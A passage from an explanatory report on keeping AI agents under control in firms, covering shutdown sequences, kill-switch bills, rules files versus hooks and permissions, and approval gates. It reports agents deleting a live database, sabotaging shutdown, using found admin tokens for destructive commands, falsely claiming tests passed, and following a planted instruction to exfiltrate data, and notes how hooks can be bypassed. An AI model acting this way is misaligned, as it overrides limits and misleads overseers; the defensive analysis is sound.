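Fences also depend on good records. A queue can refuse orders that rely on the cancelled authority only if each order includes a record of the authority behind it. Delegation credentials, which name every link in the chain, can also provide this record.

### After the order has gone

Suppose the ordering agent submits the order for 400 monitors at 10:00. At 10:04 the head of procurement notices the quantity and presses a switch that makes the harness refuse all further tool calls. The switch works immediately, but how much it achieves depends on how far the order has already been processed.

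| Where the order is at 10:04 | What she still has to do |
|---|---|
| In the firm's own queue | Hold the queue and delete the order |
| With the supplier, who has not accepted it | Ask the supplier to disregard it, and hope that the message arrives in time |
| Accepted by the supplier | Negotiate a cancellation, because the firm may already have a contract |
| Paid for and on a lorry | Arrange a return and a refund |

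The switch affects the €64,000 only in the first case, though it may prevent a second bad order. If the principle is that a person can stop the agent, the switch satisfies it. But the firm more likely wants to be able to stop the purchase, and the switch is a poor fit for that principle.

An abrupt stop can make things worse. At 10:10 the supplier emails the ordering agent to ask whether 400 is correct. The agent can't reply because the harness now blocks its tool calls, and nobody else reads its mailbox. The supplier waits until the afternoon and then ships the monitors.

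This problem is more dangerous in chemical plants, where shutting a valve at the wrong moment can cause the release the operator was trying to prevent. Trained staff therefore shut the plant down in a set order, as Perez describes. A standard for machinery similarly distinguishes cutting the power immediately from bringing the machine to a controlled stop and then cutting the power.

The engineering firm could write its own short shutdown sequence. The harness first refuses new tool calls and holds the order queue. It then lists every action in progress and forwards the agent's mailbox to a named buyer. The IT department revokes the agent's credentials and shuts down its server only after those steps are complete. Revoking the credentials first might leave the buyer unable to cancel an order, if the supplier's website accepts cancellations only from the account that placed it. Somebody should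 also copy the log to a place the agent cannot reach before anyone cuts the power. These steps would bring the system closer to the "safe state" that the EU's AI Act leaves undefined.

The firm can also delay irreversible actions. Perez suggests that law could require a gap between an instruction and its final effect, for example by holding a money transfer before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable. If the harness had held every order for fifteen minutes, the order for the monitors would still have been in the firm's queue at 10:04, and pressing the switch would have been enough to stop it.

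A hold of this kind differs from an approval because the order goes ahead if nobody does anything. It is useful only if

time to notice + time to act < length of the hold

If the head of procurement reads her notifications only at five o'clock, a fifteen-minute hold achieves nothing, and the firm would need a hold lasting most of a day. A hold that long would be a nuisance for routine orders and could be dangerous for replacement safety equipment. Perez would delay only actions whose potential harm justifies the wait, and would make exceptions where waiting is itself risky.

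### What two bills would require

Binding rules on stopping AI are rare. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies and found a binding stop requirement in seven. Only three of those, from the EU, Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping an AI system in operation. No American law written for AI provides for this, which is why the government had to use export controls against Anthropic's models.

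It is unclear whether the law should focus on giving people the legal authority to stop a system or on making companies build the technical means. Perez studied reports of 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nothing stopped the system in about 80% of them. In 632 cases a stop was possible but absent, and 506 of these lacked legal authority. Cases involving agents or physical harm usually lacked the technical means instead, and this finding is the relevant one for purchasing agents. The overall split is less certain than it appears, because two language models classified the incidents and the high figure for legal authority depends partly on a decision to treat deepfakes as a legal problem.

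California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown" of a model's training, the model itself and every derivative under their control. Developers would also have had to set out in advance when they would use this ability, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability in some circumstances.

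A newer federal bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would make a company able to do four things:

1. stop a model from producing output
2. end users' access to it
3. suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
4. shut the system down

The bill applies to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. A company is covered if it offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The engineering firm would have no duties under the bill, but its model provider probably would.

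Suspending one account is the most useful of the four measures for the engineering firm, because it could stop the purchasing agent without affecting the provider's other customers. But all four work at the provider's end, so none stops an order already in the firm's queue. Perez also notes that the list leaves out the underlying servers, processors and power supply.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security respond to a "covered incident" by ordering the company to take any of the four measures, or a milder one, in proportion to the danger. No American official now has this power. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. They also include sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down, so the behaviour Palisade observed would count if it happened in ordinary use.

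A company that receives an order must preserve the model and its operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must verify this by an audit, an inspection or some other forensic check. This is a strong provision because an acknowledgement alone proves little. The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but must obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

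The bill has several weak points. The Secretary can act only after an incident has occurred, not when one is imminent. Perez adds that an order has no time limit and no conditions for resuming. A violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, which could cover a shutdown switch that turned out not to work. The duties also fall on the company as a whole, so the bill identifies the official who may give the order but not the employee who must carry it out.

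Another gap is that the bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during structured testing. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the Anthropic withdrawal and to a July 2026 incident in which agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. The bill might not have applied to the OpenAI incident, because the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

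Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Broadband Breakfast reported that in late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January, when Lieu joins the leadership of the new Democratic majority in the House.

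### An alarm without a duty to stop

A shutdown switch is of little use if the person who learns of the danger has no duty to use it. In the OpenAI incident, Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its systems and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face acted on what it detected because it controlled the systems at risk and had a strong reason to protect them.

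Many warnings go to people with much less power to intervene. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to a state office. These can include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring. According to Perez, neither law specifies what the office should do with the report or gives the office authority to interrupt the model. The model could keep running even if the developer reports on time and the office files the report correctly.

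Courts can examine such failures only after they happen. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the July incident. The state alleged that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*).

The same gap can exist inside a firm. Suppose a monitoring program detects that the agent has ordered 400 computer monitors for an office with 40 desks, and emails a warning to a mailbox that six people share. The program has worked, but none of the six is specifically responsible for acting on the warning. Better monitoring would not help much. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor caught 94.7% of violations by agents, on average 3.7 steps before they happened, but early warning is useful only if somebody acts on it.

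The firm could require the head of procurement, or a named deputy when she is away, to respond to the warning within ten minutes. If neither responded, the harness would stop the agent automatically. Perez points out that a machine can halt first and call a person afterwards. The head of procurement would then be accountable for the ten-minute limit, for what counts as a warning, and for any decision to overrule one.

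She should also be the only person who can restart the agent. Otherwise, an impatient office manager could switch it back on because the monitors are late. None of the laws that Perez examined specifies who may return a system to service, or on what evidence.

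## Constraints written in files

A shutdown switch stops an agent that is already doing something wrong. Firms also try to prevent wrong actions by writing constraints in files before the agent starts. These constraints can be prose that the model reads, settings and small programs that the harness applies, or permissions that the operating system enforces on every program on the computer. The same rule gives very different guarantees depending on which of these forms it takes.

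Suppose the engineering firm's IT department uses a coding agent to maintain the ordering tool's software. The production (live) database holds every order and every supplier's bank details. The agent is supposed to work on a test copy with invented data, and the IT manager's rule is "Do not touch the production database."

### One rule in three forms

The quickest way to express the rule is to write it in a rules file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session. The rule is then only an instruction, which an agent can violate. The coding agent in Baracaldo's example deleted a live database despite a clear instruction to change nothing.

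The IT manager could instead put the rule in the harness's settings. In Claude Code, adding `Bash(psql *)` to the list of denied actions makes the harness refuse any command that starts psql, a widely used database program. The setting also blocks psql on the test copy, where the agent needs it, and the agent can still connect to the live database with a short Python script.

A hook can be more precise by checking each command before it runs and blocking any that contains the live database's address. It would still allow a Python script that contains the address, because the command would only be `python report.py`.

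Some settings and hooks appear to enforce a rule but don't. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) notes that in Claude Code, a list of allowed internet domains blocks nothing unless someone also turns on a strict mode or a centrally managed lockdown. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes a working system in which one hook blocks destructive commands, while another, after an edit, only prints a reminder about documents that usually need a matching change.

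The operating system can keep the agent from reading the live database's password. The firm runs the agent under a separate user account and lets only an administrator's account read the file that holds the password. Every program the agent starts has the same limits as the agent's account, so a Python script it runs can't read the file either.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, used file permissions in an experiment with four coding agents. The agents ran under an account that could not read the hidden tests used to mark their work, and a search of 807 step records found no case of an agent reading them. But Dhuri had accidentally left access keys for four AI companies in every agent's environment, the set of values that a program inherits when it starts. One agent listed its environment and printed all four keys. A firm therefore needs to know where its passwords and keys are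 stored before it can use file permissions to protect them.

| Form | What applies it | What it guarantees | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence in AGENTS.md | The model | Nothing, though it makes a breach less likely | A model that overlooks the sentence or reads it differently |
| A denied command or a blocking hook | The harness | The harness refuses every command that matches | Any route to the database that the pattern doesn't match |
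| A restricted user account | The operating system | No program under that account can read the protected password | A second copy of the password, or an agent with administrator rights |

Even the restricted account doesn't enforce the whole rule. If the agent writes code that makes the ordering tool delete old orders, and the firm releases it, the tool will use its own password to delete them from the live database, even though the agent itself never connects to it. The firm would have to catch this by testing or reviewing the change before release.

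### Who can change the rules

A coding agent edits files, and its rules file usually sits in the same folder as the code, so the agent can rewrite its own rules unless the firm prevents it. If the settings are in that folder too, the agent may be able to delete the entry that blocks a command, much as the purchasing agent could restart itself by editing the file that contained the word "stopped".

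Hassanzadeh Aliabadi kept job applications and other personal records in a repository (a shared folder with a full history of changes) that three agent tools edited daily. The agents' permissions depended on the type of file. They could freely add records such as log entries, but they needed explicit approval to change a rule or a check. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) found a project with a similar policy for skills, which are reusable instructions for a particular task. The agent may write new skills, but they do not load until a person approves them.

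If a policy like this exists only as a sentence in the rules file, it is just an instruction. To enforce it, the firm can have an administrator's account own the rules, settings and hooks, and give the agent's account read-only access to them. The folder that contains them also needs protection because on Linux, for example, an account that can write to a folder can normally delete a read-only file in it and replace it. Since the agent has to write to the code folder, the firm should store the settings and hooks somewhere else.

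People can change the rules too. Any developer who can edit the code can usually edit AGENTS.md, and one in a hurry might delete the sentence about the database to finish a repair. The project's history will record who deleted it, but someone has to check the history to find out.

Neglect is probably more common than tampering. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files never changed after the day they were added. Xu and Wu also found that, for 24 days, a rules file in the repository of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, contained an instruction for agents to update a document that no longer existed. The IT manager should therefore own the rules file, as the head of procurement owns the ordering agent, and should have to explain what is in it.

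### What developers write

Gao and colleagues collected 40,079 configuration files for coding agents from 8,893 public software projects. They used two language models to look for statements that matched any of Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles, and checked the models' answers against human judgments. Such statements appeared in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects. Some of these statements describe ordinary good engineering practice that happens to fit a principle, so the figures don't show how many developers were thinking about ethics.

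Accountability was the most common principle, appearing in 20.6% of files. The researchers read 95 of these files closely and sorted what they found into four categories, which can overlap:

- 60% required a person's approval before the agent acted
- 41% told the agent to ask a person for a decision, for example when a task was unclear
- 18% made a person the owner of the finished contribution
- 16% required a person to review the result

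Most of these rules therefore cover only one part of accountability, the power to intervene. The person who approves an action is probably whoever is working with the agent that day, and may not be its accountable owner.

Some files make accountability harder. Of the files the researchers read, fifteen covered whether to credit AI for its contributions, and six of those contained instructions to remove the credit. One included the line "Nothing carries AI attribution". An investigator who relied on that project's history could not tell which changes an agent had made.

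The files also mostly protect the people who write them. Of the excerpts analysed, 57% mentioned developers, maintainers or other members of the project's community, and only 20% mentioned the software's users or society. None of the 93 files on fairness addressed discrimination, and most dealt with translation or accessibility. This is partly to be expected, since the files guide work inside a project. But a rules file for the ordering tool could easily protect the developers' unfinished work without mentioning the suppliers whose bank details are in the database.

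Almost all of the ethics-related content is prose. Settings, hooks and files that connect agents to outside tools made up just 1.4% of the files containing it, partly because such files are rare overall. One exception, a settings file, blocks a command that discards recent changes, evidently because someone had stopped trusting instructions to prevent its misuse. A note in the file says, "Destructive resets have caused work loss multiple times."

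Yan measured how many written security rules a developer could enforce without writing any code. A language model identified 870 security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files and compared them with Claude Code's built-in controls, and two security practitioners checked a sample. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how strictly Yan defined a match. The figure was 4.4% under the strictest definition, which required a control to cover the whole rule without also blocking many safe actions.

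Two rules from the same file show the difference. A setting can enforce "Do not run rails credentials", because it names one command. No built-in setting can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because the harness would have to read each change and recognise a secret. A hook could scan for secrets, but Yan excluded hooks because somebody has to program them. The 4.4% is therefore a measure of what developers can enforce easily, not of everything that software can enforce. (The search for rules also missed about a third of those in the files.)

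Yan calls CLAUDE.md a "write-only channel". A program with a mistake in it may fail to run or fail a test, but a CLAUDE.md file containing a security rule that nothing enforces looks exactly the same as one in which a working control enforces every rule.

### How often agents follow the prose

The best evidence from real projects comes from Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*. They linked 621 snapshots of rules files to 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that agents had made under those rules. They then had a language model write a small test program for each instruction whose effects a commit could reveal. This let them check 2,053 instructions against at least one relevant commit.

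On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits, but few instructions were near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and 37.3% of them never. The average was 66.0% for GitHub's Copilot and 52.2% for Claude Code. This difference remained when the researchers excluded instructions with little evidence.

These figures are rough. Half of the instructions had three relevant commits or fewer, and about a quarter had only one, so a single commit often determined whether an instruction was classed as "always" or "never". The split remained, however, among instructions with at least five commits. The test programs are a bigger worry. One of the researchers inspected 94 of them and found that only 71.3% correctly tested the instruction. Some were too strict because they treated an example in the file as a requirement, while others tended to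 report compliance when they found no evidence either way.

The study also couldn't test rules like the one about the production database, because a commit shows what the agent changed in the code but not which databases it connected to while working. Only a log of tool calls or database connections would show that.

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested whether the layout of the file affects whether a coding agent follows an instruction in it. The instruction was simply to begin every new or modified function (a small unit of code) with the comment `// @tracked`. Across 1,650 Claude Code sessions, McMillan varied the file's length (from 25 to 500 lines), the instruction's position, the number of files, and whether a second file contradicted the instruction.

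File length, rule position, the number of files and contradictory instructions had no detectable effect. The evidence is good for length and contradiction, but for position and number of files the study can rule out only effects larger than about six percentage points. Shortening the file or moving the important rule to the top may therefore achieve less than developers hope. Having a file at all had a large effect. The agent added the comment in 67.7% of functions under the study's standard conditions, but never added it without a file.

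Compliance tended to decline as a session went on. Each further function reduced the odds of compliance by about 5.6%, which over ten functions multiplies them by

0.944¹⁰ ≈ 0.56

An agent that began with a 75% chance of complying would fall to about 63%. This is an average, and one of the three longer tasks showed no steady decline. McMillan noticed the pattern only after collecting the data, so it needs a separate test. If it holds, the agent will be least likely to follow the rule about the database late in a long session.

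A rule has no effect if it never reaches the model. Yang, He and Zhou, whose study Dhuri cites, found that agents opened a project's policy file on AI contributions in 12 of 347 runs when nobody reminded them to. That count excludes files that the harness loads automatically, but the harness only does this for files with the right name. The version of Claude Code that McMillan used did not read AGENTS.md by default, so McMillan had to add an import line to CLAUDE.md. A firm that switched to another agent could fail to notice that the new one never read its AGENTS.md.

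Agents can also follow a rules file that is out of date. Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the rules file described one way of writing code and the existing code consistently used another, as happens when a team changes its methods but doesn't update the file. In 160 runs with Claude Code and Codex CLI, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

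Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two sources reach the model. The file arrives as an instruction, which Claude Code introduces with "you MUST follow them exactly as written". The code arrives as tool output, and developers train models to give tool output less weight so that text hidden in a document cannot take control of the agent. Adding a sentence that told the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicted with the file raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

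This rate of obedience is much higher than the one Voria and colleagues found. Xu and Wu used newer models, small projects and simple conventions, and any of these could explain the difference. It would be wrong to conclude that agents generally ignore rules files. Current agents may follow most simple rules most of the time, which is good enough for a style of writing code but not for protecting a live database. If an agent obeys the rule in a share *p* of the sessions where it is tempted to break it, the chance of at least one breach in *n* such sessions is

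1 − pⁿ

If an agent obeys an instruction in 99% of sessions, the chance of at least one violation in 100 sessions is about 63%. The formula assumes that sessions are independent, which may not be true, since Voria and colleagues found that agents tend to follow a given instruction either always or never. But the firm can't know in advance which kind of instruction it has written.

### Turning prose into checks

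Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, tried to get more out of rules files by converting their sentences into programs automatically. The system works in several steps:

1. It splits the file into separate instructions and keeps the headings above each one, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" doesn't become a rule for the whole project.
2. A language model rewrites each instruction as a complete statement.
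3. The model sorts the statements by what a check would have to examine: a command, the text of the code, or the structure of the project.
4. A coding agent writes the checks.
5. The checks run while another agent works, and tell it what it has done wrong so that it can correct itself.

The rules file for Microsoft's VS Code editor forbids the command `npm run compile`. When an agent tries it, the system blocks the command, displays the rule and points to the approved alternative. In a test on 300 programming tasks, agents with only the written instructions complied with 67.0% of the constraints. Adding these checks raised compliance to 88.3% without reducing task performance. When a language model criticised the work instead, compliance was only 50.3%.

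A gap of almost 12 points remains, and some rules are hard to convert into program checks. The VS Code file also forbids one component from using another's storage just to change the other component. A program can detect that the code reads a stored value, but whether this breaks the rule depends on what the code is for. Sharma's system gives such cases to a language model and issues a warning instead of blocking, because the model may be wrong.

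Letting a model write the checks is also risky. Three in ten of the test programs that Voria and colleagues inspected didn't match their instructions, so some automatically written checks will probably be wrong too. An error in a style check is a nuisance, but an error in the database check could leave the IT manager believing the database is protected when it isn't, so somebody should test that check by hand.

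Checks seem to stay useful longer than prose rules, though the evidence is thin. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five past failures with and without the fixes that had followed them. The newer model finished four of the tasks, and in three it didn't repeat the failure even without the fix. In the fourth, it failed to update a count in the documentation whenever the check was missing, and the check caught this every time. The study covers one person's repository, with three runs per condition. It suggests that firms should retest old rules after changing models and remove any that no longer have an effect.

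### A rules file and a gate

Dhuri designed an experiment to compare a rules file directly with an enforced barrier, and archived the hypotheses and analysis code before running it. The four agents were Claude Code, Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. They worked on up to 20 small programs under one of three conditions: no rules file, a 278-word rules file, or a neutral file of about the same length. Dhuri turned off the agents' own permission prompts to keep them from affecting the results.

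With the rules file, three of the agents' scores on the hidden tests moved by less than 2.5 percentage points, but Codex CLI's fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The file told the agent to implement exactly what the task required, but also to make certain operations, such as payments, require an idempotency key, a code that stops a repeated request from taking effect twice. Codex CLI required the key for operations where the task hadn't mentioned it, so the hidden tests, which didn't supply one, failed.

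Dhuri wrote both the file and the tests, had not noticed the conflict, and accepts that Codex CLI's reading was defensible. The result comes from six of twelve small programs, with one run each. It shows that one sentence can have two reasonable meanings, and that a firm may discover this only when it changes agents. It doesn't show that rules files generally make agents worse. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex CLI also reported that the task was complete and all tests passed while more than half of the hidden tests were failing. Its own tests did pass, so its report would not have alerted anyone.

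In the second part, three of the agents faced temptations that a rules file might be expected to guard against. These included a forbidden shortcut, a destructive command alongside a powerful access token left in a file, an instruction planted in a document, and a suspicious software package. A gate between the agents and the service they were using filtered requests by comparing each one with a list of forbidden requests, without using a model.

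Agents tried to make forbidden requests in five of the 90 steps run behind the gate. All five steps involved OpenCode with DeepSeek, and the gate blocked all 11 requests. Three of these steps ran without the rules file and two with it. In one of the two with the file, the agent tried a destructive command seven times, once with an administrator's token from a backup file. Its final message then cited the rule in AGENTS.md that required a second person's confirmation. The agent had tried the command even though this rule was in the model's context throughout, and the gate protected the data.

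However, a mistake in the experiment's script spoiled the main comparison. Dhuri had meant to test agents with and without the rules file, both with the gate and without it, but the script always put them behind the gate, except in the test of the software package, which had no gate. Only the agents with the neutral file worked without the gate, and their forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. The experiment therefore can't show whether a rules file reduces successful breaches. Each condition also had only 15 runs for each temptation, too few for the statistical conclusions Dhuri had planned to draw.

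Dhuri knew every forbidden request in advance and put it on the list, so the gate's perfect record doesn't show that it can stop a forbidden request that isn't listed. The hook that searches for the live database's address has the same limit. It will stop any command that contains the address, but it won't protect a backup server that nobody mentioned.

### What only prose can do

A constraint written in prose can cover cases that nobody listed. One example is the instruction "If an order looks out of proportion to the request, ask the person who made it." An order for 400 monitors is out of proportion for an office with 40 desks but might be fine for a new headquarters. A fixed limit would block both orders or allow both, and anyone writing a more elaborate rule would need to know in advance which facts matter. A model can compare the order with whatever information it has about the office.

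Many of the instructions Gao and colleagues found are of this kind. One tells the agent to "stop and tell the user which variables are needed" when information is missing, instead of working around the problem. Software can detect a particular workaround, but not workarounds in general.

Some evidence suggests that such instructions affect risky behaviour as well as coding style. In Dhuri's experiment, in all five runs without the rules file, OpenCode used the powerful token it had found. With the file, which included a rule against using credentials not given for the task, the token did not reach the service in any of five runs, although the gate blocked one attempt. Five runs prove little, but Yan cites earlier research that found a similar effect, in which removing one sentence about a task's scope raised the rate of actions outside that scope from zero to 17.1%.

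Prose instructions can also draw attention to choices that look purely technical. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, point out that an agent adding a feature may decide how long to keep personal data, or whether to write it into a log, without anyone having considered the question. They advise teams to decide which choices an agent must refer to a person, to pair instructions with checks, and to record who approved what. Someone must describe the choices that need referral in prose before software can detect any of them.

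The head of procurement can also read a rule written as a sentence. If the rule exists only as a hook, which she can't be expected to read, she has to trust the IT department's account of what the program does. If it is written in words as well, she, the finance director and an auditor can compare the program with it. This matters for accountability because she can hardly justify a constraint she has never understood.

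So the firm should use all three forms of the database rule. The sentence in AGENTS.md explains the purpose and tells the agent to use the test copy. The hook catches obvious mistakes and can repeat the explanation when it blocks a command. The restricted account protects the password if the other two fail.

The three forms can stop matching without anyone noticing. If the firm moves the live database to a new address, the sentence will still be correct, but the hook will keep searching for the old address and let every command through. The IT manager could test for this safely by having someone send the hook a harmless command containing the new address and checking that the hook refuses it.

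## Approval gates in stages

An approval gate holds an agent's action until a person, or a checker the firm has authorised, allows it. The three forms of the database rule set in advance what the coding agent may do, but no fixed rule suits actions that are usually fine but occasionally disastrous. Placing a large order is one such action, so the firm's €5,000 rule makes these orders wait for a person.

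Requiring approval for every action would use up most of the time the agent saves. Firms therefore set approval gates only for some types of action and some phases of work, and can relax them for an agent with a good record.

### Reading, proposing, changing and deleting

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts each action in three steps. The harness first applies the rules that forbid actions, and these rules override everything else. It then applies the rules that permit low-risk actions. Any remaining action goes to a person. As at Dayos, the risk depends on how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it.

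In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Narasimha (2026) also considers where the action happens. The design is for agents that manage programs on large groups of servers. Engineers try out changes in development, rehearse them on a copy of the live system in staging, and run the real service in production.

| Type of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
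| Propose a change, or do a trial run | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, because a person reviews the proposal before it takes effect |
| Change | Automatic | Notify a person | Wait for approval |
| Delete | Wait for approval | Wait for approval | Refuse |

Under this scheme, the firm's coding agent could rewrite the order form freely in development. In staging, the IT manager would get a message about the change, and in production the agent would have to wait for her approval. It could never delete a live program, though it could propose the deletion for a person to carry out. Narasimha recommends giving agents a way to propose any change they could otherwise make directly, because proposals come with a history and are easy to reverse.

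The four types in the table overlap. Adjusting how many copies of a program are running is a change, but setting the number to zero in effect shuts the program down. The gate therefore has to check a tool call's arguments as well as the tool's name. Reading can also do harm that can't be undone, for example when an agent reads a supplier's confidential quotation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of software practitioners in which 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, but 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data.

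Approval gates that cover only irreversible actions would rarely interrupt people. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million tool calls made through the company's public API, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. A model made that estimate, and about half the calls came from software engineering, where people can undo most actions. A purchasing agent would probably take a higher share of irreversible actions.

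### Planning, drafting and executing

A gate can also come at different points in the same task. When the office manager asks for 40 monitors, the agent might first produce a plan to buy them from an approved supplier for no more than €7,000. It then drafts an order with a supplier, a quantity and a price, and finally submits the order.

A gate at the planning stage lets a person correct a mistaken goal before the agent has done much work, but it can't catch later errors. In the order that went wrong, the number changed from 40 to 400 when the sourcing agent passed the task on, so a reviewer of the plan would have approved the right number. A reviewer of the draft would have seen the wrong one. A gate just before execution is the last chance to catch a mistake, though by then the reviewer may be reluctant to hold up work that looks finished.

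Some products, such as the coding agent Devin, ask a person to approve the plan instead of each step, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). This is much safer if the plan contains limits that software can check. If the head of procurement approves "40 monitors, no more than €7,000", the harness can compare the final order with those figures and refuse an order for 400. If she approves "equip the new office", the harness has no figures to check the order against, so a person also needs to see the draft order.

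People also seem to like checking an agent's work partway through. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming the work at intermediate points to confirming it only at the end.

### Autonomy that an agent earns

The firm could start by reviewing every order and relax the gate as the agent proves reliable. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, propose doing this with an error budget, a method that engineers already use to decide how much unreliability an online service can afford. The budget is

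B = (1 − target) × number of decisions

If the firm wants 99% of orders to be right and the agent places 1,000 a month, its error budget is ten a month. The agent gets more freedom while plenty of the budget remains. As errors use it up, people take back more decisions, and once none is left, the agent gets no new freedom. Errors include policy breaches, actions outside the task and excessive costs.

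This is better than a manager's general impression, because the agent can lose autonomy as well as gain it. But the budget counts only errors that somebody finds. If nobody checks the orders that go through automatically, the agent will appear to have a perfect record and will gain still more autonomy, so the firm would have to keep auditing a random sample of those orders. The formula also gives an order for 400 monitors the same weight as an order for the wrong pens, so the firm needs a separate budget for serious errors or a permanent gate on expensive orders. Telukunta and colleagues do keep immediate human approval for high-consequence actions.

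The record also covers only one version of the agent. If the supplier replaces the model, a year of good orders from the old model is much weaker evidence about the new one. No test has yet shown that error budgets make agents safer. The paper's three studies only classify past failures, existing tools and public deployments.

### What makes an approval valid

Suppose the order for 40 monitors comes to €6,400, and a senior buyer clicks "approve". That click should release the order only if several conditions are met.

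The buyer needs enough context to judge the request. Narasimha would show her who asked, why, the exact arguments of the tool call, and a preview of what it would change. Many approval prompts show far less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of damage that agents had done to people's files, and uninformative approval prompts contributed to the damage in 31 of them. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it gives permission to run whatever the script contains.

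Even seeing an action's exact arguments may not be enough for a reviewer to catch a problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent told to send an auditor only the totals from a set of supplier invoices. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so a reviewer can see the problem only by tracing the file's contents back to their source.

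The researchers tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
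| The user's original instructions and a full history as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Reorganising that information in the last step may also have helped, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Even with the best screen, reviewers who knew their task was to judge requests approved about a quarter of the harmful ones. The best screen also took twice as long to use as the short description.

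An approval must apply to only one action. In Narasimha's design, the approval contains a digest of the tool and its arguments. If the buyer approves 40 monitors and the agent then submits 400, the digests differ and the gate refuses the order. The approval also expires, so the agent can't use it months later at a price that no longer makes sense. The firm should also mark each approval as used. Otherwise the agent could submit the same order twice before the approval expires, perhaps because the supplier's first confirmation got lost.

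If the buyer refuses an order for 400 monitors, the agent might try another supplier for the same quantity. Salerno and colleagues recommend that approval systems let people specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach.

### When the facts change after approval

The buyer approves the order at 10:00. At 10:20, before the agent submits it, the finance team adds the supplier to the firm's banned list. The approval should then lapse, even though it hasn't expired and the digest still matches. Zabolotnii proposed this for any change in the inputs or the rules.

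*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) separates an approval, which is the record that a person made a decision, from an allowance, which is the software's current permission to act on it. When a buyer approves an order, the software records every fact the decision depended on, such as the price, the buyer's authority to approve it, the version of the policy and the supplier's status. If any of these facts changes, the allowance is cancelled and the software checks the order again under the new facts. Changing the fact back doesn't restore the old allowance. The software makes a final check immediately before the action, and no new information may enter the record between the two.

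The researchers replayed 42 invented cases through this system and a simpler one that checked each action only once. In 15 of the cases, a change after approval made the approval invalid.

| Result | Checked once | Checked again after changes |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated approvals found, of 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Actions held before they took effect | 0 | 14 |
| Effects compensated afterwards | 0 | 1 |
| Requests sent to a person, of 43 | 5 | 14 |

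The one effect that got through was valid when the system released it but became invalid before the outside action finished. Nothing inside the firm could have prevented that, so the only remedy was to compensate for it.

These numbers show that the design meets its specification, but not how much it would help a real firm, because the researchers wrote both the cases and the rules and chose a comparison system that could not notice changes. They acknowledge that an ordinary policy check just before each action would catch many of the same problems. That check would have caught the banned supplier, for instance. The extra record is more useful when an investigator later asks which approval the agent relied on and whether it was still valid.

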